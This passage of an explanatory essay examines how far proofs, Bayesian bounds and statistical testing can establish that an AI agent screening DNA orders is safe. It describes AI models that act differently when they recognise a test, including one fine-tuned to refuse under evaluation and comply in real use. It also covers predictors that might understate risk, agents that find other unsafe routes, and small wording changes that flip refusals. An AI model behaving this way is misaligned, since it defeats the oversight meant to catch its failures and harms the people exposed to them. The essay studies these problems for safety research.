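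Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, judged that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verifiers can usefully handle. Computers also round the numbers they calculate with, so a proof that treats those numbers as exact describes a slightly different network. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks this difference is enough to make the proof's conclusions irrelevant.

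A faster verifier would still need a statement to prove. For an image classifier, this might be that no tiny change to the pixels changes the label. For the screening network, it could be "the network refuses every order that contains a listed sequence", but the release gate already guarantees the important part of that with much less effort. "The network refuses every harmful order" would be more useful to prove, but a verifier can't check it until someone defines "harmful".

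Another option is to replace the network with something easier to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automated method turned a network that had learned to add numbers into Python code. A proof showed that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training. Addition is a task people already understand, though. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a policy can be far more complex than the world it operates in. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays chess well.

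That is a reason to check each output individually. A gatekeeper requires a proof, from any source, before an output can take effect. At a million orders a day, it would have to decide about twelve every second. When nobody finds a proof in time, the order waits or the gatekeeper refuses it, so a weak prover costs the companies business but does not make them less safe. The specification still has to cover combinations of orders, because a customer could buy a dangerous sequence in several harmless pieces, perhaps from different companies.

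The developer can already prove that the system releases no listed sequence, either through the software or through a gatekeeper that compares text. This proof needs no model of the outside world, which puts it at level 5 on the world-model scale. Without a model of biology, the companies cannot prove that the system releases nothing harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the model as covering the relationship between molecular structures and disease. It would have to cover what a cell makes from a sequence, what the product does in a human body, whether it spreads, and what else a customer might combine it with.

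The companies could try to work around the missing biology by having their model treat every sequence as harmful unless it appears on a list of well-studied harmless ones. A proof would then be easy, but the agent would refuse most new medicines, even though the specification also requires it to accept useful orders. The list would still rest on laboratory experience rather than on proof.

### Is proof the only path to control?

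Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that people can reliably control. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. People can therefore demand proof-carrying code even from an untrusted AI and check the proofs with a small, simple program. One existing checker is about 300 lines of Python. If a system has no proof of safety, Tegmark and Omohundro expect hostile AI systems to find and exploit its weaknesses.

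They want computer chips that refuse to run any code without such a proof, and a worldwide standard requiring them. Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. AI design tools would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, DNA machines would not run without a proof of safety, and drones would need one before taking off. The attack could fail at any of these points. They also expect that most of the powerful systems people deploy will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would instead help discover the algorithms and the proofs.

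Some steps in the argument are weaker than they look. A hostile system may only need a checker that accepts a false proof, as the flaws in Lean's kernel showed. A system can also lack a safety proof without having a weakness. Omohundro has since argued that every safe system has a proof of its safety, citing Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every structure that satisfies the axioms is provable. But the axioms of arithmetic also allow structures with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. A program that never fails in reality may fail in such a structure after one of these extra numbers of steps, and then its safety cannot be proved from the axioms. The claim works better as Kang and Kim's advice that designers build only what they can prove safe.

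Andrew Dickson's more basic objection, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for a proof to start from. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Proving that a sequence harms nobody, for example, would require detailed data about the bodies that might encounter it. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

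Omohundro replied that physicists do know the rules, since the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary life. Other participants doubted that this helps. Nobody has worked out from those laws alone all the ways water freezes under pressure, and an infection is much more complicated than ice. Omohundro's reply also doesn't address the missing data about starting conditions.

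His example of bridges is more persuasive. Engineers design bridges using equations, tables of material properties and design rules whose limits they know, rather than deriving each design from particle physics, and millions of bridges stand. If they wrote those rules in a language such as Lean, a checker could confirm that an AI's design follows all of them, and nobody would need to trust the AI or the company that owns it. However, the rules work partly because engineers want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could probably obey every rule and still build in a fault.

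Omohundro accepted that present engineering practice is not robust against powerful adversaries, but answered that proofs can cover every action open to a specified class of adversaries. Somebody still has to specify that class, and choose how detailed a model to use, before knowing which failure will matter. In 2024 a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. A model based on the ship's circuit diagram might have assumed that the power supply never fails, while a model of every atom in the ship would have been impossible to compute.

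Omohundro also narrowed the aim, saying that he and Tegmark mainly want software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets and records that nobody can forge, and that deciding which DNA sequences are safe is not an early goal. This is easier to defend, but it is a retreat from the 2023 scenario, in which DNA machines wait for a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the near-term goal more carefully, as synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which is again the theorem about listed sequences.

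Hatfield-Dodds thinks that meeting the full demand on DNA machines would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists don't know what much of human genetic material does. More broadly, he argues that a world model only moves the problem, because the developer must then convince people that the model matches reality instead of convincing them that the AI is safe. He would rather the developer spent that time listing possible threats and examining each one. He likes verified software but doubts that it can replace machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks that restricting AI to passive tools wouldn't last, since anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next action and carrying out the answer.

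Dalrymple and colleagues reply to both critics that every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit, so that a regulator can challenge them. They argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to show that a system meets some specification, then presumably no method can ensure that it does. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that testing avoids assumptions, but a weaker one to Hatfield-Dodds, because a test on real cells doesn't need a theory of how the cells work. It needs only the assumption that later cases will be similar, which may be much easier to support than a complete model.

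They add that an AI system can carry out a complicated dangerous plan only if accurate prediction is possible, in which case people should be able to build accurate world models too. But an attacker needs to predict only one plan that works, while a verifier's model has to be right about every plan it allows. The attacker's knowledge might also exist only inside a neural network that nobody can audit. The authors themselves expect that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or clarity.

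Their practical safeguard is to watch the system in use and compare events with the model's predictions. If the two diverge, a backup takes over. This suits the screening agent, because orders can wait while people investigate. It is harder to use in a car at speed, and it doesn't help if the first sign of divergence is an epidemic.

### Bounding harm without knowing which theory is true

Instead of trusting one world model, a developer can keep many and act cautiously. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, assume a list of theories about how the world works. Each theory $\tau$ gives its own probability that an action in situation $x$ leads to harm, written $P(H \mid x, \tau, D)$, where $D$ is the data so far. One theory on the list, $\tau^*$, is true, but nobody knows which. Every theory starts with a prior probability $P(\tau)$, and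 Bayes' rule raises or lowers it according to how well the theory predicted the data:

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)$$

An estimate of risk that averages over all theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities, can be far too low when the true theory is one of the less probable ones.

Suppose first that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. Let $\tilde\tau$ be the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. Then

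$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,P(H \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,P(H \mid x, \tilde\tau, D)$$

With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior probability on the list. For $\tilde\tau$ to have a larger product of posterior probability and predicted harm, it must then predict at least as much harm as the true theory, so its prediction is an upper limit on the real risk. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. It also assumes that the source of the data doesn't change, which stops being true as soon as customers learn from refusals and disguise their orders.

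A second result drops that assumption. Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$. This holds because the inverse of the posterior does not rise on average, so it is unlikely ever to become many times larger than it was at the start. They compare it to a share price on which nobody can expect a profit. If the price had a good chance of multiplying tenfold at some point, an investor could expect to make money by waiting for that rise and then selling.

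The developer can therefore rank the theories from most to least probable, and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. The combined posterior is never more than 1, so if $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, the true theory is always among those kept. Call the kept set $S_\alpha$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, at all times and in every situation,

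$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le \max_{\tau \in S_\alpha} P(H \mid x, \tau, D)$$

Suppose the screening agent has three theories about an order. Theory A has a posterior of 90% and predicts harm with probability 0.01%. Theory B has a posterior of 9% and predicts harm with probability 2%. Theory C has a posterior of 1% and predicts harm with probability 90%. The weighted average probability of harm is about 1.1%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the developer keeps A and B, and the bound is 2%. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the developer also keeps C and the bound rises to 90%, so the agent refuses the order.

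The theorem usually requires the more cautious setting. If the true theory started with a prior of one in a thousand and the developer wants 99% confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below one in 100,000. Almost any theory that the data have not firmly ruled out can then block an order. The developer also doesn't know the true theory's prior, so choosing $\alpha$ means guessing it. If the true theory was not on the list, the bound doesn't apply.

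Bengio and colleagues tested the safeguard in a game where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions and earns a random reward, but the game "explodes" if the reward exceeds a threshold. With 1,024 equally likely theories about which actions give high rewards, the theorem guarantees nothing unless $\alpha$ is below about one in a thousand. Over 10,000 runs of up to 25 steps, very small values of $\alpha$ made the safeguard reject almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Values near 1 let the agent earn more but led to frequent explosions. In between, the safeguard did about as well as the simple weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. When $\alpha$ was large, the safeguard usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 50%, the ones it was most important to reject.

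Learning about harm from records creates a further problem. One theory might predict when harm happens, and another when somebody *records* it. No data can separate the two while the records are accurate, and the second will fit better once someone tampers with the records. A small enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories in the set, so the safeguard can refuse the first action that would tamper with the records if the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

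All this assumes that someone can calculate the posteriors. Exact calculation is impossible for a realistic list of theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate the posteriors with neural networks. The sound bound then becomes an estimate that may improve with more computation, the weakest of the three guarantees. They also ask how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to exploit errors in the network that estimates the risk.

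### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

If training gave the network that estimates harm aims of its own, it might output falsely low risk estimates for actions that serve those aims. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to bound the probability that training produces such a network.

One proposal is to train a predictor to estimate probabilities from a fixed set of data. The data record who claimed what, for example "this author wrote that the sequence is harmless", and the predictor has to infer whether the claim is true. Its training score depends only on how closely it matches the correct Bayesian answer, not on what happens after people use its predictions. An outer program withholds any answer whose release would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much, compared with staying silent. In this proposal, a predictor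 counts as dangerous if, over a whole deployment behind this safeguard, it still raises the odds of harm beyond a second limit.

Their theorem is

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The predictors that training could start from can be sorted into narrow bands by how inaccurate they are. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest dangerous fraction in any band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band. The proof is short. Whichever band training ends in, the dangerous fraction there is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over the bands is too.

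The difficulty is showing that $R_{\text{shell}}$ and the factor by which training can multiply it are small enough to give a useful limit. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a billion and training can multiply it by at most a thousand, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot can cause severe mental harm to 100 people only if its safeguard wrongly approves 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They offer this only to give a sense of scale, since the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real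 errors often share a cause, and one false belief about psychology could produce thousands of them.

They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because nothing in the training rewards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. In practice, neither $C_{\text{bad}}$ nor $R_{\text{shell}}$ can be computed directly. Researchers could show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove that it is small. The formula is proved, but the safety claim depends on informal arguments about these two unmeasured quantities.

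It also doesn't cover honest mistakes from too little data, deliberate misuse or hostile queries, and it measures harm by the best answer the data support, which could be wrong. The screening agent is a poor fit because one mistaken approval may be enough to cause a disaster, without any coordination.

### From requirements to specifications

Every approach so far needs someone to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system searches for ways to satisfy it, as with a robot vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt so it can clean it up again. They hope that AI can help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict.

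*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and identifies specification as the bottleneck in giving formal guarantees for agents built on language models. It reports that AI cannot yet reliably translate plain English into formal language. On one benchmark, models translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning, although far more were grammatically correct. A proof checker would not catch the errors in meaning.

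Dantas and colleagues also found that blocking bad actions one at a time can work poorly. In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A gatekeeper for DNA orders could have the same problem if its specification covers single orders but not a customer's whole plan.

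These figures are tentative, as the reviewers gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty because those seven each depend on one or two studies in narrow settings. Language models also improved quickly during the review period, so newer ones may well translate better.

### ARIA's attempt to build it

The largest practical test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple founded and led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan of early 2024 was to demonstrate that the most advanced AI can deliver real economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical fields. Technical Area 1 was to build a toolkit for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs, and Technical Area 2 was to develop specialised AI systems that use it.

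In November 2025 ARIA dropped its original plan for the second part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI systems had improved faster than expected, so expanding the toolkit, which the next generation of AI could use, made more sense than paying for specialised systems.

Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and the programme is moving towards applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first fields. These are sensible choices because a specification there mostly has to describe software and circuits, which already have good mathematical models. But both fields are very different from biology, and from the settings an AI system would face if it acted freely in the world.

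Safeguarded AI now has a narrower route to new funding. ARIA's procurement plan lists a £10 million rolling call from August 2026, shared with another programme, Scaling Trust. ARIA reviews applications every quarter, expects to fund only a small number of projects and may fund none in a given round.

ARIA says the toolkit still has to mature into infrastructure that outsiders can use. The programme has therefore not yet achieved its aim of showing that an advanced AI system can do valuable work in a safety-critical industry under a guarantee of this kind. Its change of direction suggests that finding proofs may not be the main obstacle, since general AI systems are learning to do that without a special programme. It is harder to build world models and specifications that people have good reason to trust.

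## What testing can show about rare failures

Testing the screening agent doesn't require a world model, but the tester has to infer its failure rate from a limited number of runs. Passed tests cannot rule out failure, though enough of them can show that failures are rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent wrongly approves a fraction $p$ of the dangerous orders in some collection, and testers draw $n$ of them at random. The agent refuses all $n$ with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were large, such a clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck, so statisticians discard every value of $p$ that gives it less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies

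$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, after $n$ independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. The 300,000 clean tests in the DNA example therefore support a limit of one in 100,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the testers see a single failure, the 95% limit rises to about $4.7/n$. Fixing the fault doesn't restore the lower limit, because the repaired agent is a different system and its test count starts again from zero.

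To show that the agent makes at most one wrong approval in a billion decisions, the companies would need about three billion tests without a wrong approval. At a million tests a day, that would take 3,000 days, or more than eight of the ten years they plan to use the agent. More computers would shorten the wait, but somebody would still have to supply three billion realistic orders and establish the right answer to each.

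Suppose the target is one failure per billion decisions, and the test requires three billion decisions without a failure. An agent that only just meets the target has only about a 5% chance of passing. An agent with a tenth of that failure rate would pass about 74% of the time.

Testers can leave out harmless orders, because only a dangerous order can lead to a wrong approval. If one order in a million is dangerous, one wrong approval per billion decisions equals one per thousand dangerous orders, and 3,000 tests on dangerous orders without a wrong approval are enough. This calculation depends on the one-in-a-million figure. If a hostile group starts sending dangerous orders by the thousand, the rate of wrong approvals rises in proportion, even though the agent is no worse than before.

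### Why nobody tests software to one failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes the aviation guideline under which a flight-control function may fail no more than once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so by the rule of three, showing this through testing would take about 342,000 years of running without a failure. Testing a thousand copies at once would take about 342 years.

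Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish the very low failure rates such software requires. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, don't remove the need for excessive testing.

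The other way to avoid so much testing is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and rely on the versions not failing together. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, they fail together on one input in ten billion. But Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such rates. Checking directly that joint failures are that rare would take about 30 billion tests, so the second version would not reduce the testing needed.

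The screening companies would face the same difficulty if they had two AI models read every order. Two models trained on much the same text could easily share a blind spot, and a test on 300,000 orders would be too small to reveal a rare shared failure.

Also in 1993, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about rates like one failure in a billion hours. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

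Aviation still requires very low failure rates, but it relies heavily on controlling how engineers write software. Its main software standard requires them to trace their work through the whole development process. Levy and Perl point out that the usual inspection methods, such as reading the source code, don't carry over to a neural network, whose behaviour is spread across learned weights.

### What prior belief adds

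The rule of three uses only the test results and ignores whatever else developers know about the agent, such as how they built it. Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge by starting with a prior belief about $p$ and updating it as results come in.

Suppose first that the developer knows nothing and treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean tests, the probability that the next $m$ are also clean is

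$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

If $m$ equals $n$, this is almost exactly one half. So after 300,000 clean tests, there is an even chance that the agent will approve at least one of the next 300,000 dangerous orders from the same collection. The developer can be 95% sure of no mistake only for about the next 16,000 orders.

Clean tests look much more reassuring under a stronger prior. Suppose the developer is already 90% sure that the agent never approves a dangerous order from the collection, and gives a 10% chance that it has some flaw. If every size of flaw is equally likely, 300,000 clean tests cut that 10% to about one in 2.7 million. The drop is this large because the developer assumed that a flawed agent would probably fail often.

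Now suppose the flaw, if there is one, makes the agent approve one dangerous order in ten million. An agent with the flaw would pass all 300,000 tests 97% of the time, so the clean record lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 9.7%.

The test results are identical in both cases, but the conclusions differ by a factor of more than 200,000. Testing is very good at ruling out common flaws but provides almost no evidence about rare ones, so confidence about rare flaws has to come from elsewhere. Good sources would be a proof about part of the system or a long record with a very similar system. A developer's general optimism is a poor source, and a regulator who doesn't share that optimism has no reason to accept a conclusion based on it.

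### When the tests differ from real use

All these calculations assume that each test is a random draw from the same population of orders that the agent will handle in use. If the populations differ, more tests only give a more precise estimate of the wrong failure rate.

A hostile customer chooses orders deliberately rather than at random. Even if the agent approves only one in 100,000 of the dangerous orders in the testers' collection, a customer who discovers what is special about that one order can copy the trick, and the failure rate for this customer may be close to 100%. Small changes to an order may be enough to get it approved. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20% after minor changes to the wording or format.

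Conditions also change even when no one is attacking the system. Biologists publish new methods, customers order new kinds of sequence, and the companies update the model. If they replace it every month, each version makes about 30 million decisions. Even if staff checked every decision and found no error, the rule of three could not put the upper limit on the error rate below one in ten million before the next version arrived. The developer can carry evidence over from the old version only by arguing that the two are alike in the respects that matter. Boeing made a failed argument of this kind when it used a military tanker's record as evidence for an airliner that differed from it.

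### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. It could learn to do this without intending to deceive, if tests happen to share some feature that real orders lack.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates the danger with simulated agents that have to cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids the lava regardless, while another tries to take as few steps as possible and follows the safe route only when it sees enough guardrail.

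| | Failures in 100,000 tests | Failures in 100,000 runs in use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that always avoids lava | 9 | 24 |
| Agent that watches for guardrails | 8 | 48,381 |

The dangerous agent did slightly better in the tests. It failed eight times in 100,000 runs, so the standard calculation puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.014%. Its failure rate in use was more than 3,000 times that. The test was large and the statistics were correct, but the test runs contained a clue that was often missing in use.

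Santos-Grueiro's theorem generalises the example. It applies when testers see a system's behaviour in only finitely many situations, the system can react to clues about whether it is in a test, and some safe system and some unsafe one behave identically in every tested situation. Every possible test record then has the same probability under both systems, so no rule for interpreting the records can distinguish them. The proof is almost immediate because the last condition supplies most of the conclusion, but the theorem is useful because it makes clear that more testing of the same kind cannot help. It doesn't show that any particular AI model is unsafe, and Santos-Grueiro explicitly rejects the inference that behavioural tests are useless.

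Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to teach Llama-3.2-3B, a small downloadable language model, to print "refuse" when its instructions indicated an evaluation and "comply" when they indicated real use. On prompts it had not seen before, it chose the intended label every time. Anyone who tested it only in evaluation mode would have seen it choose "refuse" every time, as a cautious model would.

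However, the switch often failed when Santos-Grueiro paraphrased the instructions that signalled the mode. The model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and in about two-thirds of cases it printed neither label. When it did print one in response to paraphrased "real use" instructions, it chose "refuse" 501 times and "comply" once. The paper treats the fall from 100% to 15.9% as a measure of uncertainty about which policy the model will follow, but most of the fall happened because the model didn't keep to the format. The experiment shows that ordinary training can create a model that switches behaviour on a clear signal. It doesn't measure how often leading models recognise tests on their own, or how they behave when they do.

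One remedy is to make tests look more like real use. Let $I$ be the information that the model's surroundings give it about whether it is in a test, and let $V$ be the largest difference between the probabilities of any behaviour in tests and in use. Santos-Grueiro shows that

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

If the model can't tell a test from real use, $I$ is zero and it has to behave the same in both. The screening companies could approach this by mixing test orders in with real ones. But the inequality is far too loose for rare failures. To guarantee that behaviour differs by no more than one in a billion, the companies would have to reduce $I$ to $5 \times 10^{-19}$, whereas a perfect clue would make it about 0.69. Nobody could measure a leak that small. The date alone is a clue, since every test takes place before the use it is supposed to predict. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026)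 uses the same idea of leaked information only descriptively, and doesn't claim that anyone can measure or eliminate the leak in practice.

### Certifying a failure rate from a fitted curve

Researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test than whether the system passed. A narrow pass is a warning, but counting only failures ignores it.

Levy and Perl propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure rate and a range of conditions, and that developers then certify their systems with two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) starts from one input, such as a photograph in which a network correctly detects a pedestrian. It makes many small random changes to the photograph and records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer after each change. If these scores follow a bell curve, their average and spread determine the whole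 curve, including the probability of scores more extreme than any seen in the tests.

Suppose the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network makes a mistake if the score passes 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and if the scores follow a bell curve, the chance of passing it is about one in a billion. A thousand tests could be enough to produce this estimate, whereas counting mistakes would take three billion.

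RoMA needs fewer tests because it assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. Student's t with five degrees of freedom, another common distribution, is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. With the same average and standard deviation, it gives a chance of failure of about one in 3,500. RoMA checks whether the scores fit a bell curve and rescales them if they don't. A large sample would probably reveal this particular distribution, but the check can examine only scores that the tests produced, and the failures are much further out.

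Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer on 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. It took less than 16 minutes, whereas the exact method took hours and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger problems. For language models that received text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the bell-curve check, so the formal guarantee did not apply in those cases. The estimates were still close. In one comparison, RoMA gave 94.44% against a true figure of 94.61%. That is impressive for estimating ordinary reliability, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times a failure rate of one in a billion, so this comparison is no evidence that RoMA can measure such a rate.

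To describe a whole category of inputs, gRoMA applies RoMA to a random selection of them and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general theorem about how far an average can stray from the truth. Levy and Perl say that the inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples a target of one in a billion requires. At 99% confidence, with a margin of one in a billion, the answer is

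$$n \ge \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

At a million inputs a day, this would take about six billion years. Simple counting with the rule of three needs about 500 million times fewer inputs, provided there are no failures. Hoeffding's inequality needs so many because it allows for scores anywhere between 0 and 1 and ignores the fact that nearly all of them are close to 0. Levy and Perl concede that it is very conservative. They present their emergency-braking example as a proof of concept and leave certification of a deployed system to future work.

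RoMA also excludes malicious inputs by design and models failures as random accidents, like glare on a camera. This makes sense for a braking system but leaves out the screening agent's main problem. Randomly changing a few letters of a dangerous DNA sequence is very different from what a customer determined to evade screening would do.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so it may refuse a harmful question 999 times and answer it on the next attempt. To assess risk beyond the test set, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to estimate the probability of a bad answer to each question, even if none has appeared. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions.

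Jones and colleagues studied $Q(n)$, the highest probability of failure on any one of $n$ questions, and found that $-\log Q(n)$ usually falls as a power of $n$. They fit this relationship to the ten highest-risk questions in the test set and extrapolated to larger $n$.

Suppose the worst of 100 test orders has a 1 in 10^6 chance of slipping past the screening agent, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, from 6 to 4, while the number of orders has grown tenfold. If that pattern continues, the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 orders, 1.7% for 100,000 and 6.5% for a million. The developer would have good reason to worry even if the agent had refused every order in the test.

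Jones and colleagues tested the method mostly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used four versions of Anthropic's Claude models and checked the forecasts against much larger sets of questions. Forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of settings, forecasts of the worst probability were that close 72% of the time. The average error in those settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off.

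Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the questions. A developer who needs an upper limit still can't use a method that is too optimistic a third of the time. It is more useful for warning developers, in time to fix the problem, that a model with a clean test record will probably fail soon after release.

The method assumes that the questions asked in use come from the same source as the test questions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries adapt and that their experiments don't account for this. They checked forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of questions. They expect the line to continue to billions, but nobody has checked it that far. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion orders would be a millionfold extrapolation.

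### Estimating rare failures from a model's internals

The tests described so far treat the model as a black box, but its developer also has the weights and can observe the signals that pass between layers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether this access can reveal failures too rare to find by random testing.

The experiments estimated how often small language models, with one to four layers, would choose a particular word, or piece of a word, as the most likely next output. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times. If that many random tests never produced the chosen output, the rule of three would give an upper limit on its probability of about one in 22,000.

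The more successful approach was importance sampling, which searches for unusual inputs that cause the failure and then corrects for how unusual they are. Suppose one order in a million contains a certain odd feature. Testers could give the agent 5,000 such orders and find that it wrongly approves 50 of them, or 1%. Multiplying by one in a million gives a failure rate of one in 100 million from this source, which random testing could hardly have detected. But the testers have to find the odd feature and know how common it is. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest outputs the search often finds nothing and the estimate falls to zero. This error is especially serious for safety, because testers who get an estimate of zero can't tell whether the danger is absent or they failed to find it.

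Wu and Hilton's other approach works with activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. It splits each recorded activation into a part that pushes towards the rare output and a part that doesn't, then combines every part of one kind with every part of the other. From 65,536 activations this makes about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, enough to register an event as rare as one in a billion. The calculation treats the two parts as independent. Parulekar and Liu find that in practice this assumption usually makes rare outputs look more common than they are.

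Their own method breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of likelier ones. If 10% of activations reach the first stage, 10% of those reach the second, and so on for nine stages, the failure has a probability of one in a billion. Each stage needs only a modest number of samples. On most of the small models, the method was more accurate than the independence shortcut when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. When the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, the shortcut could do better because it errs towards overestimates, so a developer concerned with catastrophes may prefer it despite its lower accuracy. The new method samples from a fitted model of the activations, so its estimate can be wrong if the fit is poor in the rare cases.

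Wu and Hilton did this research at the Alignment Research Center, which has since pursued the more ambitious aim of calculating such probabilities from a network's structure. The center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take around $10^{18}$. Butler and Finelli criticised the same multiplication for separately written programs, but here an analysis of the network would establish the independence, which tests could not do.

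Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did a version of this for simple networks with random weights. Their algorithm starts from a mathematical description of all the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the average of the activations, how they vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve, without running the network on any input. With about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, it estimated probabilities around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. With the same computation, random sampling does worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,700.

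Because these estimates come from a model's weights, they could eventually help with models that recognise tests. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* expresses the hope of detecting a model that conceals its aims even if it behaves well on every training input. The calculation still requires a description of the inputs and a reliable way to recognise a catastrophic output, which for the screening agent again depends on how "dangerous" is defined.

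The methods also don't yet work on trained networks, because training creates patterns that the calculation leaves out, and these patterns may be what causes a rare failure. The Alignment Research Center would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match random sampling by analysing the structure of even a model with just 432 parameters, from *AlgZoo*, its collection of small trained networks. An AI agent capable of screening DNA orders would probably have billions of parameters.

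## Safety cases and the judgement that a good outcome is likely

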